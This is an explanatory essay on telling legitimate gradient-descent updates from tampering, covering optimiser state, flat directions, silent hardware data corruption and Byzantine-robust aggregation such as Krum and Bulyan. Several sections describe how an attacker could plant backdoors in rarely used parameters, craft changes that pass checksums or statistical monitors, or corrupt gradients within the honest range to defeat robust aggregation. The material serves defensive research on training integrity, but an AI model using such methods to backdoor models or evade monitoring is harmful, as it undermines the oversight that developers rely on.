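# Telling legitimate training updates from tampering in gradient descent

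## How gradient descent accepts every change to its parameters

Engineers train almost all neural networks by gradient descent. A network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Cauchy in the 1840s and its random-sampling version to Robbins and Monro in the 1950s. A long training run now spreads over many machines, and a chip may miscalculate, a participant may send false numbers, or an intruder may overwrite a file. Such changes are hard to tell from legitimate updates, and the difficulty starts with the formula for a single step.

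### One training step

Write θ for the list of all parameters. The loss is one number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the text. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. Moving against the slopes lowers the loss. Computing them over all the data at every step would take too long, so each step uses a small random sample, a batch. With g(t) for the gradient on the batch of step t, and η for the step size, the rule is

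θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t)

The difference between θ(t+1) and θ(t) is the update. Two honest steps from the same parameters will differ, because their batches differ.

Most large models use a rule with some memory. The usual choice is AdamW, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, still treats as the reference optimiser for language models. It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

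m(t) = β₁·m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g(t)

r(t) = β₂·r(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g(t)²

Both start at zero, so the algorithm first rescales them (the hats below), and then computes

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·θ(t) − η·m̂(t) / (√r̂(t) + ε)

Here m smooths out the differences between batches, r adjusts the step for each parameter separately, and ε prevents division by zero. The factor with λ, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The two averages and the step counter make up the optimiser state. Ranganath puts the size of the two averages at about eight gigabytes for a billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some recent models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, use a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of their weight matrices and AdamW for the rest.

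Ranganath writes all these rules as a single map whose only inputs are the current parameters, the gradient, the optimiser state and a handful of settings such as η and λ. None of these inputs records how the current parameters came to have their values. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) note in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* that, under the plain rule, the next parameters depend on the present ones, the random draw and the step size, "regardless of how the method arrived" there. This is normally convenient, because engineers can stop a run, save a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters, usually with the optimiser state) and resume next week. But training also continues from a number that somebody typed into the checkpoint just as it would from one that took a month to compute.

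Convergence theorems for gradient descent offer little protection against tampering, because they assume well-behaved errors. The standard assumptions are that the batch gradient is unbiased, meaning it equals the full gradient on average, and that its variance is bounded. Bottou and colleagues make somewhat weaker assumptions, requiring that the average direction be close enough to the true one and that the variance grow no faster than the squared gradient. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) also allows biased noise whose variance increases without limit over time. Even its proofs require the errors to satisfy stated conditions, and someone with write access to the parameters can make changes that violate them.

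### A change that training repairs and a change that it keeps

A model might have two parameters, w and v, and a training loss of w²/2. The slope for w equals w, and the slope for v is zero because v affects the output only on inputs that never occur in training. If training starts at w = 1 and v = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first legitimate step takes w to 1 − 0.1·1 = 0.9 and the second takes it to 0.81. Each step removes a tenth of the current value of w.

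Suppose that after the first step someone adds 0.5 to w. It now stands at 1.4 where it should be 0.9, and the loss jumps from 0.405 to 0.98. Training carries on and removes a tenth of the extra error each time. Ten steps later 0.17 of it remains, and after fifty steps less than 0.003. Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, studied this kind of self-repair in general, for disturbances of any size and unknown cause, such as corrupted memory. They proved an upper bound on the number of extra steps that a disturbance costs. For a single disturbance of size δ after step k it reads

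log(1 + δ/(cᵏ·D)) / log(1/c)

where D is the starting distance from the optimum and c is the factor by which each step shrinks the remaining distance. With c = 0.9, D = 1, k = 1 and δ = 0.5 the bound comes to 4.2 steps, which is also what the example actually loses.

If the same person now adds 0.5 to v, the loss stays at 0.405. The slope for v is still zero, so later steps don't change it, and v is still 0.5 after a million steps. Qiao and colleagues' bound fails here because nothing shrinks along v, so c equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. Weight decay does shrink v, but slowly. With a step size of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, v loses 0.003% of its value per step and is still about 0.37 after ten thousand steps. Weight decay also shrinks legitimate and injected values at the same rate, so it doesn't work as a check for tampering.

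A parameter like v is well suited to storing a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the trigger never occurs in the training data, the backdoor does not affect the training loss.

Real models contain parameters much like v. A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that in models with separate input and output tables, the input row of a token absent from a step changes only through weight decay, and without decay keeps its starting value. They searched a range of models for under-trained tokens and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, including 462 tokens in Llama 3 70B. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of a newer model,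 Gemma 3, includes 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused. Rows for unused tokens are less like v in models that use one table for both input and output, as the first Gemma models did, because predicting any token produces a gradient for every row of the output table.

### Flat directions in large networks

Unused tokens are easy to list. Far more often, an insensitive direction combines thousands of parameters that leave the loss almost unchanged when they move together. One can find these directions with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue near zero means the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

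Much of the flatness comes from redundancy. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that in certain ReLU networks, symmetries guarantee a number of exactly flat directions that grows with the square of the width, whatever the data.

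In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied a network with 410,880 parameters that classifies small photographs. They rescaled its inputs so that 100 patterns of pixels carried most of the variation, and compared the network with a simplified linear version of itself. In the linear version, only 900 directions have appreciable curvature. Another 383,232 leave the function unchanged on every possible input. The remaining 26,748, about one in fifteen of the flat directions, change the output only for patterns that hardly vary in the training data. These are the directions that resemble v. The familiar remark that most directions in a network are flat therefore overstates the room for hidden tampering, though 26,748 directions is still plenty.

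Moving a network's parameters along flat directions can change its behaviour considerably. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) did this to trained networks in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. In one test, agents steered a boat round a track and collected points for entering certain tiles clockwise. All ten trained agents followed the track. The researchers then shifted each agent's parameters to change its actions as much as possible while preserving its points. Three of the ten then moved on and off a single tile, scoring points without progressing round the track. Someone monitoring only the points would not have noticed the change. In an image classifier, a shift of 1.3% in the size of the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed the internal representations more than replacing the network with an untrained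 one would have. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of directions that are flat grows as networks get wider and shrinks as the task gets harder.

All of this evidence comes from small and medium models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also reports mostly near-zero curvature in a small GPT-style text model. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) gives a first rough estimate of the spectrum for a model of 120 billion parameters, but does not settle what share of the directions is flat. The claim that the largest models have many directions like v is so far only a reasonable extrapolation.

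### Where a change can enter

Someone can tamper with any part of a training step. They can add or alter documents before training starts, or change only the order of the documents, which changes the batches and therefore the final parameters.

In a large run the batch is too big for one machine, so many machines, called workers, each compute a gradient on their share. The system averages the results and applies the same update to every copy of the model, so a false gradient from one worker affects all the copies. The risk is greater when the machines belong to different owners. In split learning, for example, a client holds the first layers of a network and receives its gradients from somebody else's server. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that the approach lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training. A gradient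 can also be corrupted in memory after it has been computed correctly, for instance by a faulty processor. The stored parameters and the optimiser state can also be altered, since they stay in memory between steps and on disk between sessions.

If someone inserts a false entry for v in the running average m, AdamW keeps moving v for many steps, and each step correctly applies the update rule to the current state. Anyone who recomputes the run from a point after the intrusion will find every step correct. The system in *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore adds a check, absent from gradient descent itself, that each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

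### Three questions about an update

A monitor, meaning any person or program that checks updates during training or afterwards, can try to find out three different things:

- whether the declared training rule produced the update from the recorded state and the declared data. If so, it is a legitimate update, and otherwise an injected change;
- whether the update resembles honest ones, in size, direction or some other statistic;
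- whether the effect of the update is harmful.

People easily slide from one of these to another, and the answers come apart in ordinary cases.

| Case | Produced by the declared rule? | Similar in size to honest updates? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary step takes w from 1 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| An odd batch gives an unusually large gradient | Yes | No | Usually not |
| A memory error adds 0.5 to w | No | No | Barely: about four steps lost |
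| Someone spreads a change to a parameter like v over thousands of steps | No | Yes | Yes, if it builds a backdoor |
| Planted documents in the declared data teach a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the rule produced an update is the most definite of the three questions, and answering it requires repeating the computation. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, treats a step as a function of the weights and the batch, so the starting weights, the data and their order determine the result. Berghoff adds that verifying the procedure does not show that the data is free of manipulation. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, replays the computation with the same optimiser, loss, batch schedule, random seeds and starting state. In practice, two machines that follow the procedure correctly may still get slightly different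 results because they add numbers in different orders.

Resemblance takes less computation to check, since it needs only statistics of the updates. It is also weaker evidence, because somebody may fabricate a log with plausible statistics without running the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, therefore combines statistical tests with recomputing a random sample of the run.

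### The burden of false alarms

Honest updates vary, so any test that checks whether an update resembles them will reject some honest ones. The share it rejects is its false alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1% per step, a million honest steps produce about a thousand false alarms. If the run also contains one tampered step and the test is certain to catch it, only about one alarm in 1,001 is real, and somebody has to investigate the rest. Keeping the expected number of false alarms to one for the whole run requires a rate of one in a million.

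Shorter runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports two pilot runs for Portuguese language models, each about 12,000 steps long, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about twelve false alarms per run. In the pilot that combined AdamW with Muon, the standard deviation of the gradient vector's length was 1.61 times its average, so gradients well above the average length were part of normal training. With AdamW alone, the step-to-step changes in length were about two and a half times as volatile. A threshold that suits one of these runs would suit the other badly, although they differed only in the optimiser.

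Loosening the monitor's threshold reduces alarms but lets more small changes through. In the two-parameter example, spreading an addition of 0.5 to v evenly over a million steps means adding only 0.0000005 per step.

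## Faulty processors that alter a training run without an error message

A processor with a small defect can alter a training run without any intruder. It can multiply two numbers, return the wrong product and report no error, and training then continues from the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers, sometimes returning a non-zero value where the right answer was zero. The machine's logs and health reports contained no trace of the fault. To isolate it, the engineers had to cut a test program from 430,000 lines to 60.

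Memory chips use error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored number has changed. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that these codes do not help if the processor computed the wrong number in the first place. They list ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes of such errors. Radiation can also flip bits, but this is comparatively rare on the ground.

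### Fifteen faulty machines

Most research on these faults simulates them. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, instead obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service after they failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and settings. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced bit-identical results, and any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

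Because errors build on one another, the researchers measured them at three levels. For single computations, they compared the two machines' outputs after each block of the network, then overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's before the next block began. For gradients, they let a whole step run before copying the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one. For the long-run effect, they let both machines train without correction.

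Three of the fifteen machines made no errors in the first test. On most of the others, errors were rare and came in bursts, but on the worst machine 2.9% of attention block outputs were wrong. At the worst moment on another machine, the wrong outputs were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value.

The errors in the gradients were much smaller. The largest, across all steps and machines, was 5.1% as long as the true gradient. An error of that size is easy to overlook in normal training, given how much the gradient's length varied in the *Tucano 2 Cool* pilot runs.

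Without correction, the parameters on the faulty machines moved steadily away from those on the healthy machines over 2,500 steps, while the loss curves stayed nearly identical. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, then also began to drift quickly. Machines with frequent errors and machines with rare ones mostly drifted at similar rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then makes the two runs diverge. This fits the flat directions described earlier and means that the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor measure of the damage.

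Faulty processors did damage some models during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions. On one machine, the loss shot up shortly before the end of a run, and the model got every test question wrong. The same machine also ruined the model for a second task. On two other machines, the loss jumped in the middle of a run, but training recovered.

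The remaining models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine, though they often gave different answers. In five of the six tasks, they differed from the healthy machine's model no more than a second model that the healthy machine had trained on the same data in another order. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the impact of silent data corruption correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

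### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, but that count covers only the faults that stopped the job. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, continuous check on training at ByteDance, which found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs (the processors that do most of the training) in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. The 18 incidents work out to one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate. Thirteen of them fell in the first half of the period, and the rate dropped as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

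*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases whose history the researchers traced, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time the researchers repeated the work, others about once in a hundred million attempts. Nobody knows the true rate. The blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring it "a contradiction in terms", because a count includes only detected errors.

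### Alarms on the loss and the gradient norm

The check that adds the least computation uses the loss and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector), which training already produces. A monitor can raise an alarm when either suddenly jumps.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested when this works by flipping chosen bits during the training of small language models. In most runs the norm stayed near 2. It rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, only when the fault occurred in the backward pass, the part of a step that computes the gradients. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, left the norm at its usual level, but the parameters ended up different in every run.

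Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in a language model's "queries" and "keys" barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest deviations at the end of training. The model uses queries and keys to compute how much weight each token gets when it processes another. The next operation converts the results into weights that add up to one, so even a huge error produces weights of normal size. The model then draws on the wrong tokens, which distorts its gradients. These experiments used models of about 130 million parameters and far more faults than real hardware produces.

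Zheng and colleagues compared several checks on faults that they had injected themselves:

| Check | Faults found | Average delay | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | None |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | None |
| Limits on the optimiser state | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| Replay in two groups | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every intermediate result | 100% | 0 steps | Over 1,000% |

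On real defective GPUs, alarms on the loss and gradient norm detected a quarter of the faults. Every checkpoint saved between a fault and its detection may contain the error.

Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step whenever their detector flags an update as suspicious. A false alarm therefore delays the run by only one step, and nobody has to investigate it.

### Repeating the computation

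The replay system in the table starts when engineers notice something suspicious, such as a jump in the loss. It reloads the last checkpoint, splits the workers into two groups and gives both the same data. Each group computes short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the network. If the fingerprints differ, one group contains a defective GPU, and a third group on spare machines shows which one. Engineers remove the suspect machines and training resumes within an hour. A slower layer-by-layer comparison then finds the defective GPU.

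This works only if healthy machines produce identical results. Since the order of additions affects rounding, Zheng and colleagues kept that order the same everywhere, including across the network, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

Repeating the original work also finds faults that standard tests miss. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, hardware diagnostics found only 30% of the defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. Where the right answer was −8.58×10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

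Replay after an alarm cannot catch faults that never trigger one. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues execute every operation twice throughout training, using idle GPU time to keep the overhead to 3–14%. Xia and colleagues repeat only the query and key computations and monitor the rest with less computation, with an overhead of 1.65% to 6.76%. They assume that a fault will not affect both executions identically. A defect that produces the same wrong number twice would escape any check that repeats the work on the same chip.

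To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later in the same step. Lei and colleagues compare fingerprints of the two versions, which adds almost no overhead. This check alone found 12 of their 18 incidents.

### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, and there is a way to check a product without computing it again. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. One can also get these sums by first adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the result:

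1·11 + 2·15 = 41

3·11 + 4·15 = 93

If the processor returns 58 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 101 and the mismatch exposes the error. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes only a million.

Rounding makes checksums on matrix multiplication much less reliable in practice. Ma and colleagues added them to training on their faulty machines, and they regularly detected errors on only one. The test had to use a more precise number format than bfloat16, which is common in training, because bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits and the checksums raised false alarms on healthy machines. Ma and colleagues also suspect that many of the faults lay outside matrix multiplication.

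Lei and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by computing the checksum before the final rounding, which is possible because GPUs add up the products in a more precise format and round only at the end. In their tests, this detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than a checksum on the rounded result could. When a checksum looks wrong, the system repeats that part of the computation while the GPU is waiting for data, and reports a fault only if the two results differ. Checking all matrix multiplications slowed training by 2.35% on average. In production, the system checks only a sample of them, which reduces the total overhead to 0.86%. Other tests later found one faulty GPU that the system had missed, whose error was in a part of the model that the checks did not cover.

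### When the error is deliberate

Unlike a faulty processor, an opponent can adapt to the check, for example by making many small changes to a parameter in the same direction. In the earlier example, the training loss does not depend on the parameter v. If a fault randomly adds or subtracts 0.0000005 at each step, most of the changes cancel, and v has typically moved by about 0.0005 after a million steps. An opponent who adds 0.0000005 at every step moves v by 0.5, a thousand times as far.

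Checking a random sample of operations also catches accidental faults more reliably than tampering. A defective GPU usually keeps making errors. If a monitor checks a random 1% of operations, a GPU that makes 500 errors has a 0.7% chance of going undetected. An attacker who alters a single operation goes undetected 99% of the time, and that one change can last for the rest of training if it is made to a parameter like v.

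An attacker can also design changes to pass the check's formula. In the matrix example, raising 43 to 44 and lowering 50 to 49 leaves the row sum at 93. Checking column sums too would expose this change, but not every combination of changes. Using sums with secret random weights instead of plain sums would make it very unlikely that an attacker's changes cancel out, although changes smaller than the rounding error would still pass.

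Comparing groups of machines works only if they fail separately. Zheng and colleagues assume at least one group is healthy because, in their experience, defective GPUs are "rare and independent". They acknowledge that comparison cannot help if every group produces the same wrong result. Hardware faults would cause this only by an extraordinary coincidence, but an opponent can cause it by changing software installed on all the machines. In *(A)iSpy* (July 2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a compromised software library could alter gradients during training without triggering the malware scanners they tested.

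Exact replay remains a strong check if the monitor uses hardware and software that the opponent does not control, and starts from a state known to be correct. It then detects any change, regardless of size or purpose. Honest results from different types of machine may differ slightly because of rounding, so the monitor has to accept small differences. Replaying every step also roughly doubles the computation and requires each worker's data, which the owners of separate machines may be unwilling to share.

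## Krum: comparing workers' gradients within one step

Workers must send their gradients to the server even when their owners keep the data private, so the server can compare the gradients with one another. At each step, the server sends the current parameters to n workers and combines the gradients they return into one update using a formula called the aggregation rule. Up to m of the workers may be Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, through a fault or malice. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine.

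The rules in this section assume that the server is honest and that all workers draw their batches from the same data, so honest gradients scatter around the same true gradient. When honest workers have different data, their gradients differ more, which makes comparison harder.

### One false gradient in an average

The ordinary aggregation rule is the average. Suppose five honest workers send gradients of 5, 9, 10, 12 and 14 for a single parameter, with an average of 10. An attacker controls a sixth worker and wants the average to be −100. Six numbers with that average must add up to −600, and the honest ones contribute 50, so the sixth worker sends −650. In general, a worker can move the average to any value U by sending

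n·U − (the sum of the other gradients)

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this works for gradients of any length and for any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight. An attacker who doesn't know the other gradients exactly can compute one honest gradient, assume the others are similar, and miss the target only slightly. If the guess is off by 1 for each of the five honest workers, the average is off by 5/6.

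The server could discard −650 by choosing the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which among these six is 5. But this rule fails if the attacker also controls a seventh worker and has it send −100. The gradient nearest the average of all the gradients always has the smallest total. The sixth worker's −650 pulls the average of all seven to exactly −100, so the server picks the seventh worker's gradient.

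### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' solution was Krum, which ignores distant gradients when it scores each one. For every gradient, the server finds the n − m − 2 nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them. It then uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update direction and discards the rest. With seven workers, of which two may be Byzantine, each score counts three neighbours:

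| Gradient | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9, 10, 12 | 16 + 25 + 49 = 90 |
| 9 | 10, 12, 5 | 1 + 9 + 16 = 26 |
| 10 | 9, 12, 14 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 9 | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 |
| 14 | 12, 10, 9 | 4 + 16 + 25 = 45 |
| −100 | 5, 9, 10 | 35,006 |
| −650 | −100, 5, 9 | 1,165,806 |

Krum picks 12. That is not the honest average, but it is an honest gradient.

The proof depends on the number of neighbours because each score leaves out m + 1 of the other gradients. At most m are Byzantine, so at least one of those left out is honest. Any Byzantine gradient among an honest worker's neighbours is therefore no farther away than some honest one, which keeps honest scores low whatever the Byzantine workers send. To be selected, a Byzantine gradient needs a score at least as low. As long as n is greater than 2m + 2, some of its neighbours must be honest, so it has to lie close to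 honest gradients.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that the gradient Krum chooses points, on average, roughly along the true gradient, provided that honest gradients are accurate enough. If the model has d parameters and honest gradients have standard deviation σ in each one, an honest gradient typically lies σ√d from the true one. The true gradient has to be longer than this distance by a factor that depends on n and m, which is about 23 for 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine. Halving the noise takes batches four times as large. The true gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

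Even in the small example, the attacker can influence which gradient Krum picks. If both Byzantine workers send 14, each of their gradients scores 0 + 0 + 4 = 4, because two of its three nearest neighbours are identical to it. Krum then picks 14, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the honest average.

### Trimmed mean and Bulyan

The trimmed mean treats every parameter separately. In one common version, the server drops the m largest and m smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the original example, this leaves 5, 9 and 10, with an average of 8.

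The trimmed mean protects some parameters completely. In the earlier example, the parameter v has a slope of zero on all training data, so every honest worker sends exactly zero for it. If m workers send something else, the server discards their values and v doesn't change. Krum doesn't provide this protection, because it accepts or rejects each gradient as a whole.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed how much tampering Krum can miss. Krum compares gradients by distance, which can be the same for a small difference in every parameter as for a huge difference in one. Two honest gradients differ a little everywhere, and in a model with a million parameters these differences add up to a distance of more than a thousand standard deviations. A Byzantine gradient can therefore match the honest average in every parameter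 but one, differ there by about a thousand standard deviations, and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they typically are from each other.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 27 Byzantine workers out of 57. The attack lasted only 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum had still not recovered 950 rounds later.

Their remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a per-parameter median. The server runs Krum, sets the chosen gradient aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2m gradients. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4m selected values closest to their median. Each of these values lies between two honest ones, so a single extreme entry can no longer get into the average. But Bulyan needs at least 4m + 3 workers, so fewer than a quarter may be Byzantine. With 9 Byzantine workers out of 39, the attack that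 had defeated Krum did not affect Bulyan.

All three rules assume that a harmful gradient lies far from the honest ones, either as a whole or in some particular parameter.

### Harmful gradients within the honest range

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this assumption is false by shifting many parameters slightly while keeping every parameter within the normal range of honest values.

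Baruch and colleagues give an example with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt. To make the median for some parameter equal a chosen value above the honest average, the attacker needs 26 workers at or above that value. The corrupt workers supply 24, so two honest ones must happen to lie above it. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution, in which two workers in 50 would lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. If all the corrupt workers send the value at that point, it becomes the median. The trimmed mean gives much the same result, because with m = 24 it keeps only the two middle values.

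The figure of 1.75 is a little too high, because only the 26 honest workers can supply the two higher values. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) wrote the formula using only the honest workers, which gives about 1.43. If too few honest values lie beyond the chosen one, the attacker loses little, because the median is still among the highest honest values. Both figures also assume 24 corrupt workers out of 50, which is more than Krum (at most 23) or Bulyan (at most 11) is meant to tolerate.

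The experiments used fewer corrupted workers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the researchers corrupted 20% of the workers and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. In a second experiment, 24% of the workers used shifts of only about a fifth of a standard deviation to insert a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the image.

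| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy from the shift | Accuracy on normal images with the backdoor | Images with the trigger that the model misclassified as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Every defence did worse than the plain average. Averaging dilutes the false gradients with the honest ones, so if a fifth of the workers shift their gradients by one standard deviation, the result moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum, however, can choose a false gradient and use it undiluted. Bulyan's selection step can also raise the share of false gradients. With 51 workers, 12 of them corrupt, it selects 27 gradients, and all 12 false ones may be among them. The average is still no defence, because a single extreme gradient can defeat it. It also failed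 in another test on MNIST, where larger shifts produced a backdoor that worked every time.

According to the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, the backdoors did not hurt accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is nearly right for MNIST, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the three defended models fell by four to eight points. Baruch and colleagues argue that someone training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect, so they probably would not notice the drop.

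The attacker does not need to see the honest workers' data, because it can estimate the average and standard deviation of honest gradients from the corrupt workers' own data.

None of this contradicts the proofs for Krum, which require honest gradients to be much more accurate than they usually are. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-reviewer similarly asked Baruch and colleagues to clarify that some of the methods may still be robust in their original setting. One reviewer also objected to the claim that all existing defences share the false assumption. DRACO, an earlier scheme, computes gradients redundantly and needs no assumption about what a Byzantine worker sends. Engineers similarly repeat computations to guard against faulty processors.

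### Why small shifts add up

A shift of one standard deviation, σ, is unremarkable in any single parameter. The same shift in all d parameters puts a gradient σ√d away from the true gradient. Honest gradients are typically that far away too, so distance alone cannot distinguish a tampered gradient from an honest one.

Krum may even select the false gradient. Suppose that 12 of 51 workers all send the honest average shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter, and that honest errors are independent. The squared distance from an honest gradient to any other gradient, honest or false, is then about 2σ²d. Each gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours, so an honest gradient scores about 74σ²d. A false gradient has 11 identical copies at distance zero, and its other 26 neighbours are honest, so it scores about 52σ²d. Krum selects the gradient with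 the lowest score, which here is a false one.

Honest errors point in random directions, so averaging the 39 honest gradients would shrink them by a factor of about six. The false shift, however, keeps its full size if Krum selects it, and the attacker can repeat it in the same direction at every step. When Baruch and colleagues shifted all the workers' values by only half a standard deviation on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4%.

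Bulyan limits the error in each parameter to about the size of the honest variation, but this does not solve the problem, because a million errors of that size still add up to a thousand standard deviations. When a flat direction combines many parameters, honest gradients vary in each of them, so small coordinated changes along that direction can pass a check that would have protected v.

Some aggregation rules look for coordinated shifts of this kind by finding the direction in which the submitted gradients vary most and removing outliers along it, whichever parameters it involves. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) compares the guarantees. If a fraction ε of the gradients is corrupt and the model has d parameters, the error under a rule that treats each parameter separately can grow to about √(εd), while rules that examine all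 directions limit it to about √ε. Both bounds are multiples of the honest gradients' largest standard deviation in any direction, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 20% corrupt gradients and a million parameters, they are about 447 and 0.45.

Finding the direction exactly with standard methods takes on the order of d³ operations at every step, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. Practical versions therefore cut each gradient into short pieces and check them separately, which brings back the factor of √d. Choudhary and colleagues exploited this by corrupting 20% of the gradients, and in several tests accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%. They call the computational obstacle fundamental, which may be too strong for training with few workers, because they also mention approximate methods that take about n²d operations, roughly as many as Krum. Another weakness of the guarantee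 is that the largest honest standard deviation may itself grow with d.

### MultiKrum and the limits of any rule

Krum also discards gradients from honest workers. If all 51 workers are honest, it discards 50 of their gradients, and the update is about as noisy as one from a single worker. MultiKrum instead averages the k gradients with the lowest Krum scores. Blanchard and colleagues suggested this in 2017 but left its robustness as an open question. Practitioners still came to prefer it to Krum because it performed better in experiments.

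Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a slightly adapted MultiKrum, using a different measure. The newer analysis is sharper. It defines a robustness coefficient κ as the largest possible value of

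(squared distance from the output to the honest average) / (mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average)

over all sets of gradients and all choices of which workers are honest. The paper calls this coefficient optimal because it is the smallest constant for which the guarantee holds. The word does not describe MultiKrum, and the paper does not prove that MultiKrum is the best rule.

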